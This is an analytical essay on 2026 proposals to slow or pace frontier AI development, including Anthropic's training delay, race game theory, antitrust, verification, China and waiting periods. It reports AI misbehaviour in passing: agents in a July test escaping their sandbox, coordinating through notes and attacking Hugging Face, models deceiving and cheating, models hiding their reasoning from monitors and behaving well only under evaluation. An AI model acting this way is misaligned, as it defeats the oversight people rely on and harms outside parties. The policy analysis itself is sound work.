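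The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged this will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Those transfers may set the company back more than the delay does, since people working on safety are not improving the next product.

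Outsiders have never seen the original schedule, as Tech Trenches stresses, but Tech Trenches also provides the best evidence that the delay is real. On 26 October, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic told investors in its listing documents that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could have had legal consequences. The delay was presented as a business risk in the documents and as responsible leadership in the essay. It can be both, and its disclosure as a risk implies that it had a downside for the company.

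Anthropic also says that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic has published no way for outsiders to check that it keeps this commitment, so the company decides which research counts as safety research.

Customers noticed little of this before the listing. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The November essay then disclosed that the general release of some newer models was on hold until Anthropic got better at detecting misuse. TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* reports that Amodei admitted holding back models had led to "costly delays". Withholding a finished model reduces revenue sooner than postponing a training run, so this hold is the more convincing signal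 if it lasts. Competitors have kept releasing models. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

### The share listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. If investors were rewarding Anthropic for delaying the training, the company gave up little by doing so.

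But the rise could easily have had other causes. MSCI, whose indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day, so those funds had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares had gained about 11% the previous Friday and were up more than 3% before trading opened on Monday. Several investment banks had also begun recommending the shares, according to 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026).

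Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own to improve security, and that Claude had made this much faster. Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day. An investor could have bought Anthropic's shares because of the passage about software, without caring about the delay.

The shares were also volatile. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* that they fell by more than 10% on their second day. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a closing price of $121.04 on 3 December. With swings this large, one day's price is almost no evidence of what investors think of safety.

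The listing may matter more for Anthropic's future conduct. Parmy Olson, whom The Week also quotes, compares the company with Facebook, which kept invoking its mission after its own listing while finding harmful ways to keep users scrolling. Shareholders who accept a six-week delay might not accept a six-month one. OpenAI now expects to list in 2027 instead of 2026, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* cites safety frameworks, regulation and economic conditions as the reasons. A company with several reasons to wait has an incentive to emphasize safety, because that reason reflects best on it.

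### Motive and truth

If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is uninformative, and listeners should believe what they would have believed without it. They should not conclude that there is no danger, because a danger can be real even when a company profits from people's worry about it, as makers of smoke alarms do with fire.

A company that gave up billions of dollars because of a danger it had warned about would show that its warning was sincere, but the warning could still be wrong.

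The same applies to those who oppose restraint. Nvidia would sell more chips if there were many open-weight models, but the letter it signed could still be right about single points of failure.

Motive matters most when a claim rests on the word of the person making it. Hugging Face reported the July attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, so nobody has to trust OpenAI to believe that the attack happened. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's original training schedule or the evidence of acceleration that it redacted from METR's report, so they have good reason to ask what the company gains if people believe its claims about them.

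## The case for slowing down and the objections to it

The case for slowing down rests mostly on premises about AI systems, rival companies and governments. Outsiders can examine those premises, so the case doesn't depend on whether the people making it are sincere. But people use "slowing down" to mean three different policies, and an argument against one often doesn't apply to the others.

### Pausing, pacing and preparing

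A pause stops the training or release of more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Pacing lets capability keep rising, but more slowly than it would without limits. Building the ability to slow down later doesn't change the current rate of progress, but it prepares the measurements, inspections and agreements that a future slowdown would need.

The best score on the Epoch index has been rising by about 14 points a year. Over a year, it would not rise at all under a pause, would rise by 7 points under pacing at half speed, and could rise by 14 or more with preparation alone. Pacing can also allow progress to accelerate, and under the slowdown Dean Ball has in mind, progress would still be much faster than it is today. As a hypothetical example, he might accept a limit of 30 points in a year when automated research would otherwise have added 100. Amodei wrote that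 companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, which sounds more like a cut from the current rate.

Many critics of the employees' July statement confused preparing with pausing. The AI Daily Brief saw merit in the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. A company can stop its own work, but it can't build an international system for checking on everyone else.

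Supporters of slowing down confuse different policies too. In his August letter, Bernie Sanders told the companies that their own scientists had called for a "pause button", and demanded that they press it. As thezvi points out, the scientists had asked only for the button to exist. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would delay releases without slowing the rise in capability, which Amodei wants to limit.

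The policies can also be stages of a single plan. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts a compulsory temporary pause first among its four options because it is the simplest to carry out.

### Whether capability will outrun control

Amodei's September essay relies on five premises.

1. The capability of AI may outrun people's ability to control it.
2. Developers would use extra time to improve control.
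3. No company can slow down enough on its own.
4. Companies and governments can verify that others are slowing down.
5. The benefits lost through delay are a price worth paying.

Amodei supports the first premise by citing the recent acceleration and the attack on Hugging Face. But the acceleration alone doesn't show that capability will advance faster than control, because better AI might make control easier too. If AI speeds up research, it should also speed up safety research, and Amodei himself expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly.

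It probably will, though, unless companies make a deliberate effort. AI is best at work with checkable answers, and it is hard to check whether a model is aligned. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks. Companies have also assigned few people to the problem. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation wrote in August that, as far as he knew, about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on aligning and controlling self-improving systems.

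The policy writer Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, adds a reason to expect the gap to widen. Human researchers have so far worked slowly enough to leave months between new models, and they have used that time to test each model and fix what it broke. Automated research would shorten that time even if no one chose to. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

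How soon capability might escape control is much less certain. After METR's report on Anthropic, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz agrees that the risk is real but thinks people changed their forecasts too much, and he tells readers to prepare also for a mostly normal 2029. Such a 2029 would not refute Amodei's premise, which is only that capability may outrun control.

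### What developers would do with the time

Amodei objected to the proposed 2023 pause because he thought nobody could have used the time well. He writes that studying the alignment of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, which he says makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

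This reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown forever, since next year's models will presumably teach researchers even more. It also has to account for the danger of building those models. In 2023 there was little to learn from existing models and little immediate danger, and now there is a lot of both. Researchers also have a backlog of questions they can study without a more capable model. For example, nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed how training produced the behaviour behind the July attack.

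His reason for rejecting the 2023 pause applies less well to institutions. Even with no deceptive models to study, governments could have spent six months deciding who should inspect AI companies, or whether competitors may legally agree to slow down. Both questions were still open in 2026.

There are plenty of concrete proposals for using the time. Drake Thomas of Anthropic would like better methods for seeing what happens inside a model, more practice for independent auditors, and detailed investigations of individual incidents. Shavit suggests removing every known opportunity to cheat from an old set of training tasks, then training a model on the cleaned set to see whether the cheating disappears. These proposals make it plausible that safety researchers would use the time well, but it is less clear whether companies would assign many more people to safety. If companies kept to Shavit's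 ratio, an extra year would give about 20 researchers another year of safety work, while the other thousand kept looking for ways to make models more capable within whatever limit applied.

A slowdown would also have to be large to gain that much time. If a critical level of capability is a year away at full speed, gaining one extra year means halving the rate of progress, and gaining two means cutting it to a third. It would take almost nine six-week delays like Anthropic's to add up to one year.

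### The race between two companies

Amodei's third premise is that a company has an incentive not to slow down alone, because it would lose customers and staff to its rivals and the frontier would keep advancing anyway. A game between two companies, with illustrative numbers, shows when this argument holds.

Two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. Without a disaster, each gets 5 if both race or both slow down. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. A disaster is worth −100 to both, but there is no chance of one if neither races.

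In the low-danger version, the chance of disaster is 1% if one company races and 2% if both do. A company that races alone can then expect 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9. In the high-danger version, the chances are 10% and 20%.

| A company's choice | Low danger, rival slows | Low danger, rival races | High danger, rival slows | High danger, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.9 | 2.9 | −1 | −16 |
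| Slow down | 5 | 1.0 | 5 | −8.2 |

When the danger is low, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2.9 each, although each would have got 5 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Amodei describes the same situation. When the danger is high, a company does better by slowing down, even if its rival keeps racing. It still does badly in that case, but it would do worse by racing too.

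Geoffrey Irving claims that it is rational for a frontier developer to stop alone, because the situation has become too dangerous to be a prisoner's dilemma. He says this is not a tautology and depends on how dangerous the situation is. His claim can hold in a game between two companies. If two racers always create twice the danger of one, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, when the danger from a single racer is below about 2.8%, and better by slowing down when it is above about 4.5%. Between those values, each company does better by doing the opposite of the other, so each has a reason to wait for the other to slow down.

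Irving's conclusion also requires that stopping reduce the danger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% whether one company races or both do. A company facing a rival that will race regardless then gets −16 by racing and −18.4 by slowing, so it races. It would still prefer to stop if it trusted the other to stop too. With at least five frontier developers, one company's exit probably removes much less than half the danger. Irving answers that one company's stopping makes it easier for others to stop, which is plausible but untested.

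Companies can also misjudge how much they add to the danger. Suppose a rival alone creates a 10% chance of disaster, and a company believes it is careful enough that racing would add only one percentage point. Its payoff is then about −6.6 if it races and −8.2 if it slows, so it races. Jacob Coxon attributed roughly this reasoning to his colleagues at Anthropic. If every company believes it adds so little, they all race, and the total danger is greater than any of them thinks.

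The game also assumes that a company counts all the harm from a disaster as its own. If it counted a disaster as only −20, because most of the harm would fall on other people, racing would again be its better choice, even in the high-danger version. That is an argument for laws that make companies bear more of the harm they cause.

The companies' behaviour in 2026 suggests that each can slow down alone for weeks. Sam Altman said that giving more attention to safety would have downsides but was worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). But no company has slowed for anything like the year or two Amodei wants, and support from rivals is uneven. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that a slower pace was needed, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Yet that same month Logan Kilpatrick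 of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", as Freedom Bunker reports, and Google kept releasing new models. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model, according to ETV Bharat. He seems to think that each company can decide for itself when to wait, which works only if the third premise is false.

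### Antitrust law

An agreement could resolve a prisoner's dilemma, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026) then warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and wants the government to grant waivers.

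Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would greatly benefit established companies. They have a point, since a joint slowdown would also save the developers money and make customers wait longer for better products. The same clause about delaying a model could appear in an agreement whether its purpose was to prevent a catastrophe or to protect profits.

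Altman doesn't think companies need an exemption or a new law before they start. OpenAI would publish its own approach and hope that others learn from it and propose theirs. Companies that slow down independently face much less legal risk than companies that agree to do so. But this approach loses the benefit of an agreement, because no other company is bound to follow.

Hammond prefers an industry body under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives them some protection from antitrust claims. The exemptions would be narrow, allowing companies to share safety practices, pay for independent verification and follow a common procedure for delays.

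Regulation would avoid most of the difficulty, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. Amodei calls regulating all American frontier developers the most effective way to pace AI development, since it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. His preference for regulation somewhat weakens the cartel charge, because cartels usually want to set their own terms, but it also means his preferred plan depends on Congress.

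AI Futures Project goes further and claims that the American government could already require companies to pace development "with essentially no further preparation". A reader commented on the group's post that no law lets anyone do this. The group is probably right that the engineering would be simple, but that doesn't answer the legal objection.

### Checking that others have slowed down

A pause is easier to verify than a limit on the rate of progress. AI Futures Project suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for users. This would leave none for training, and an inspector would mostly need to check what the chips were being used for. To enforce a limit on the rate of progress, the inspector would also have to measure how capable each new model is.

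A limit on computing power alone would gradually loosen. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a fixed limit will allow three times as much effective training each year as the year before. Whoever sets the limit would have to keep lowering it or measure ability directly.

OpenAI favours measuring ability. In an essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed thresholds based largely on perplexity, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is precise but may miss what matters most. Hammond says that recent advances in areas such as hacking came mostly from the later stage of training, in which models practise long tasks. A model could become much better at these tasks without predicting text much better.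 OpenAI would also use other evaluations, which companies could disagree about. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported in October that Altman had taken employees through three proposals for pacing, and predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

Amodei's answer to the problem of verification is to place outside evaluators inside the companies, as banking supervisors work inside some banks. David Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, rejects the comparison. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that banking supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that power can reveal that a company has broken its promise, but the company can carry on.

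This is a good objection to voluntary monitoring, but Amodei also wants governments to make evaluators compulsory. Even without penalties, an evaluator could tell companies whether their competitors follow comparable standards, which OpenAI says it often doesn't know when it makes safety decisions. Reliable information might be enough to stop the race if each company would stop once it trusted the other to. It wouldn't be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that knew its rival had slowed down would gain by racing.

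### The price of delay

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows the harm a delay in medicine can do. If he is right about the cures, slowing AI down will mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived.

A rough calculation can compare the harm from delay with the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay causes 10 million deaths because treatments arrive later. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 10 million/8 billion, or an eighth of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the chance is 10%, and that a year of safety work could remove a tenth of it, should accept the delay, because that reduction of one percentage point is eight times what is needed.

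The calculation depends heavily on whether the delay lowers the risk. If companies don't use the year to make AI safer, or a less careful developer uses it to catch up, people wait longer for treatments and are no safer. The calculation also can't justify unlimited delay. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would lead to 100 million more deaths and would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1.25 percentage points to make up for them, and the later years would probably add less safety than the first.

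Slowing frontier development might delay AI's benefits by less than it delays the models. New drugs would still need years of clinical trials even if better models designed them, and most hospitals and companies have barely begun to use existing models. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, backed independent evaluation of frontier models and also wanted AI's benefits to spread faster across countries and companies, which are compatible aims. However, some of the largest benefits may need models that don't exist yet, and slowing down would postpone those benefits.

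### The China objection

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would keep going. Amodei partly shares it. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he acknowledges that the American lead limits how much democratic countries can slow down. In November he wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

America's lead over China limits how much time it can gain if it slows down alone. Suppose American developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months at full speed, and Chinese developers nine months later. If the Americans slow down and reach it in month 21, they gain nine months for safety work but use up their lead. Any further delay would let China get there first. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he estimates the lead at a year at most and refuses to give it up. His plan therefore needs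 a longer lead, Chinese cooperation, or both, which explains why its third step combines talks with China and continued export controls on advanced chips.

This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI alone, suggests that an American slowdown might slow Chinese developers too. They learn from published American research and can train their models on the output of American ones. If American developers halved their speed and Chinese developers continued at full speed, a nine-month lead would last 18 months. If Chinese developers slowed to three-quarters of their speed as a result, it would last 36 months. Nobody knows how much they would actually slow. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* lists this as one of the questions that determine whether the objection holds, along with how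 well governments enforce export controls and whether Chinese developers can get chips by renting them abroad or smuggling them.

How much America would lose by slowing down also depends on what it requires of its own developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* predicts that the next demands of safety campaigners, such as independent audits and ways to verify where chips are, will not be much more burdensome than the bills already under discussion. This is a good answer to people who cite China as a reason to oppose any regulation, but it doesn't help someone who wants to halve the rate of progress. The group PauseAI avoids the objection by asking for a treaty that China also signs.

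#### Export controls and cooperation

Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier models, and that their main task is to avoid squandering that lead. Chip controls help preserve it, but they also make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept an agreement. When Amodei made a similar combination of proposals in June, The Decoder called it "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Alberto quotes the Global Times, which described the September plan as an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

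An agreement to slow down now would leave Chinese developers behind, and the controls would help keep them there. Amodei could reply that a country that is behind has more reason to negotiate while its rival is still willing to accept the same limits. But China might prefer to negotiate after catching up, and if the United States offered to relax the controls in return for inspections, it would give up some of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

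Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how valuable an American lead over China in AI would be. He agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates about the danger of a Chinese lead. A slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military dominance over a country with more factories, and Bauschard asks how China would react if America were about to gain an overwhelming advantage. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, he sees no reason to assume that the American government would still control it. The lead would be most valuable if AI were enormously powerful but reliably obeyed whoever built it, and people who want to slow down doubt that it would obey.

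#### The answers from Hong Kong

The Chinese experts who spoke in Hong Kong in December gave little sign that China would join a slowdown. Gao Wen said regulators should not curb progress over any single worry and should concentrate on making AI trustworthy, the Free Press Journal reported. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance and moderated the session, said developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, Gao's idea of restricting only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals has a serious gap, because regulators couldn't identify those systems until one had misbehaved. Xue did not call for a slowdown, but his remark is close to Amodei's first premise.

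Gong Ke wanted the American and Chinese governments to implement the incident channel they had announced in September, by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each side must report. By December the status of the channel, and of a dialogue on AI risks announced with it, was unclear. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

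The three men are advisers or researchers and don't decide Chinese policy, but their answers suggest that an agreement to limit the rate of progress is a long way off, while an agreement to report accidents might be possible fairly soon. Reporting accidents wouldn't slow anyone down, but it would help build the ability to slow down later, since two governments that can't agree on what counts as an AI accident are unlikely to agree on how fast AI may improve.

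### People who think pacing is too weak

Some people who accept Amodei's warnings think his remedy is too weak for the dangers he describes. Drake Thomas signed the July statement while putting the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at around 40%, a number he says changes daily. Someone who believes that has good reason to want more than a moderate slowdown. Thomas still thought the statement was close to the best that so many people could agree on.

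In his review of the November essay, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If nobody finds a way to align superintelligence, pacing AI development only delays the disaster. Mowshowitz was not calling for a full pause in August, but said that could quickly change. He expected unprepared governments to either act too late or use whatever crude tool was available.

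Other critics care more about who sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is right about the commercial race to the bottom, but observes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He doesn't believe the industry can restrain itself. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, doesn't want national governments to decide either. She proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of industry and governments. An assembly could make a slowdown more legitimate, but it couldn't by itself force the US or Chinese government to comply.

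Altman's written position was firmer than Amodei's. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, jokingly implied that Altman could do something about the pace himself. But Altman and Brockman wrote in an essay that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability, and that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. A developer that couldn't show the safeguards would have to pause at the threshold until it could, with no set end date, although OpenAI describes the rule as a limit that can evolve.

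## The safeguards proposed

Amodei has made the most detailed proposals for who should judge whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient, and what the developer may do until that judgment is made. In June 2026 he called for compulsory testing of frontier models. On 30 November he expanded this into five principles for a law, covering risk assessment, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become compared with people.

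### Risk assessment before training and internal use

Anthropic has long wanted developers to assess the risks of models before selling them. Amodei now wants the law to require assessments earlier as well, when a developer starts training a new frontier model and when its staff start using the model internally. Developers would also have to disclose serious incidents, Mynavi News reports. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered them.

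Before training, though, there is no model to assess. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says it was not obvious in advance at what stage his company's models would gain their most important abilities. He expects the next models to bring more surprises, which OpenAI may not be testing for.

An assessor can still check what doesn't depend on the model's abilities, such as whether thieves could copy its parameters, whether the test computers can reach the internet, and who can stop a run at night. Several of the failures in July were of this kind. A second assessment, before internal use, could then correct the guesses about the model's abilities. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic already assesses risk before more powerful training runs and has its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, sign off on the result, but this is not an independent assessment.

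### Outside tests that can block a model

In his June essay, Amodei proposed that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers.

- Cyberattacks.
- Biological weapons.
- Loss of control of AI systems.
- Automated research that could speed up the other three.

If testing showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block a model's release or reverse it. The idea comes from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A government agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations to do it.

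An AI model can do harm before it is released, for example by attacking another company during its own safety tests, whereas an aircraft can't hurt many people before it leaves the hangar. To account for this, the November version would let the authorities stop a developer from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. They could also act when a model reached a set level of capability without the security and safety measures for that level.

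This would give officials a lot of power. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, calls them the plan's single point of failure. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so an official could decide who leads the market by delaying one company's application for two months. Amodei's June essay limits the blocking power to the four dangers and asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Fixed deadlines and a right of appeal could provide this protection. Private testers would reduce the dependence on one agency, but they would have a reason to be lenient if developers could choose their tester.

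Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further, and models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass these audits.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and he notes that the White House accord recommended something similar. These evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's, while a tester who examines a finished model sees only what the developer submits. An embedded evaluator could have heard in May that OpenAI's agents were leaving one another notes.

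His model is bank supervision, which shows a risk of placing examiners inside companies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside the largest American banks. A review the New York Fed commissioned after the crisis found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Examiners who work alongside a company's staff and need their cooperation every day tend to adopt the staff's view of what is normal.

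AI evaluators are in a weaker position than those examiners because the company they evaluate can currently also decide how much they see and what they may publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's report. A law could fix part of this by giving evaluators a right to see records, funding them through a levy on all developers, and rotating them between companies. Trade secrets would remain a problem, but evaluators could report secret details to the agency and publish only their conclusions.

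### Safety cases

OpenAI's rule that developers must demonstrate sufficient safeguards in effect requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the July test, the main claim might have been that no agent could harm anyone outside OpenAI. The smaller claims might have included three that turned out to be false: that each agent worked alone, that the sandbox had no way out, and that staff would stop a suspicious run.

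The method targets unchecked assumptions. It also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who can't proceed without a convincing case, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous.

But a determined author can write a persuasive case for an unsafe system. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on standards for red-teaming safety cases (trying to find flaws in their arguments) before anyone uses the model. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that developers would check one another's safety claims. Rivals know where to look for flaws and have a motive to find them. But they also have a motive to exaggerate flaws, or to go easy on a competitor who will soon review their own case, so an independent referee would help.

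### A minimum share of computing power

Another proposal would require developers to devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety research, because few of their researchers work on it now. In July 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led that work, later said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

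If a company promises safety research a fifth of its present computing power, and its total grows fourfold each year, that fifth will be only 1.25% of the total in two years. A legal minimum would therefore have to be a share of the computing power in use at any given time. An inspector could measure that use fairly easily, but would then have to decide which experiments were safety research, and a company could meet the quota with useless experiments. Neither Amodei's five principles nor OpenAI's proposal includes a minimum share.

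### The waiting period

The waiting period is the newest of Amodei's ideas and the only one aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. He treats self-improvement as a spectrum, from models writing code to filter data or making calculations on chips more efficient, as they have for years, to full self-improvement with no human involved. He wants a law that prevents full self-improvement while still allowing the kind of work models already do.

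Amodei proposes requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones. Human researchers would use the time to study the new model before it helped build the next. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic is testing a version of this with a 14-day wait that starts when training ends. Safety and security research is exempt from the wait, but it may use the new model only if the company has judged the model safe for internal use. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the delay could grow over time.

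#### What a wait does to the loop

Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build a new generation of its model, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The cycles would last 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, and so on, and their total would approach 240 days but never reach it. In practice, training takes some minimum amount of time, so the cycles would stop shrinking at some point. But the developer could still go through many generations before anyone had properly studied the first.

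A waiting period adds a fixed number of days to each cycle. The table shows how long it takes before each generation can start helping with research, assuming all work on the next generation stops during the wait.

| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 120 days | 134 days | 210 days |
| 3rd | 210 days | 252 days | 480 days |
| 5th | 233 days | 303 days | 683 days |
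| 10th | 240 days | 380 days | 1,140 days |

With a 90-day wait, the tenth generation arrives after more than three years instead of eight months. However short the cycles become, a developer could complete at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait. The 14-day wait would therefore barely limit a runaway loop, though it does give researchers a first look at each model.

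The table overstates the delay because researchers would keep working during the wait, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) accounts for this by adding the wait to the AI Futures Project's latest simulation of how AI research might accelerate. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

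That is far less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain from pacing. In the 60-day case, each day of waiting added about 2.1 days of delay. At that rate, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer, because the 14-day wait added more delay per day than the 60-day one. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than the number of days in the law. The results depend on one simulation from a group that expects AI to take over research quickly.

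A waiting period would slow progress that comes from automation, but not progress that comes from human researchers and more computing power. OpenAI says the steep improvement in its pretraining in 2026 came mainly from long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly from automation.

#### What counts, and who would notice

Amodei's June proposal identified frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Computing power is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. The waiting period instead depends on a "significant" gain in capability, which would need to be defined. If the law set the bar at three points on the Epoch index, a developer could make three one-point improvements, like the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, and never have to wait. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed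 a waiting period would prevent this.

The starting point of the waiting period also matters, because developers save working copies of a model throughout training. A nearly finished copy could help with research before the wait began, unless the rule covered those copies too.

Capability research is even harder to define. A technique that stops a model from cheating on programming tasks improves safety but also makes the model a better programmer. A new model might repair a tool that every researcher uses, or write text that later becomes training data. A narrow definition would allow much of this work, while a broad one could stop safety work that the wait is supposed to make time for.

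Outsiders couldn't see most breaches of the waiting period, so without embedded evaluators it would depend almost entirely on companies' honesty. Each request to a model can leave a record inside the company, which an embedded evaluator could use to check which teams had used a new model and for what. Anthropic has begun to require its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, which would leave evaluators fewer places to check. But OpenAI's agents already do far more work than a few evaluators could read through, so evaluators would have to sample the records or rely on other AI systems to sort them.

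### Limits on how capable AI may become

Altman and Brockman's proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is more about how capable AI becomes than how quickly it advances. Its first principle is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though this limit could loosen as people become more capable. Its second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

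The first principle would apply even if alignment were solved, because Altman and Brockman think people might still be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would not limit how capable models could eventually become, provided that each generation completed the wait and met the safety standards.

To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can monitor the model. Pachocki wants a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors in place before anyone crosses that threshold. That would address the fear employees described to Axios that models are learning to hide their reasoning.

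The post gives no numbers or dates, names no enforcer and assigns no role to government. It leaves the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence to "society". Altman called the plan a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit.

### Perplexity

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Perplexity is higher when the model gave less probability, on average, to the tokens that actually came next.

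perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

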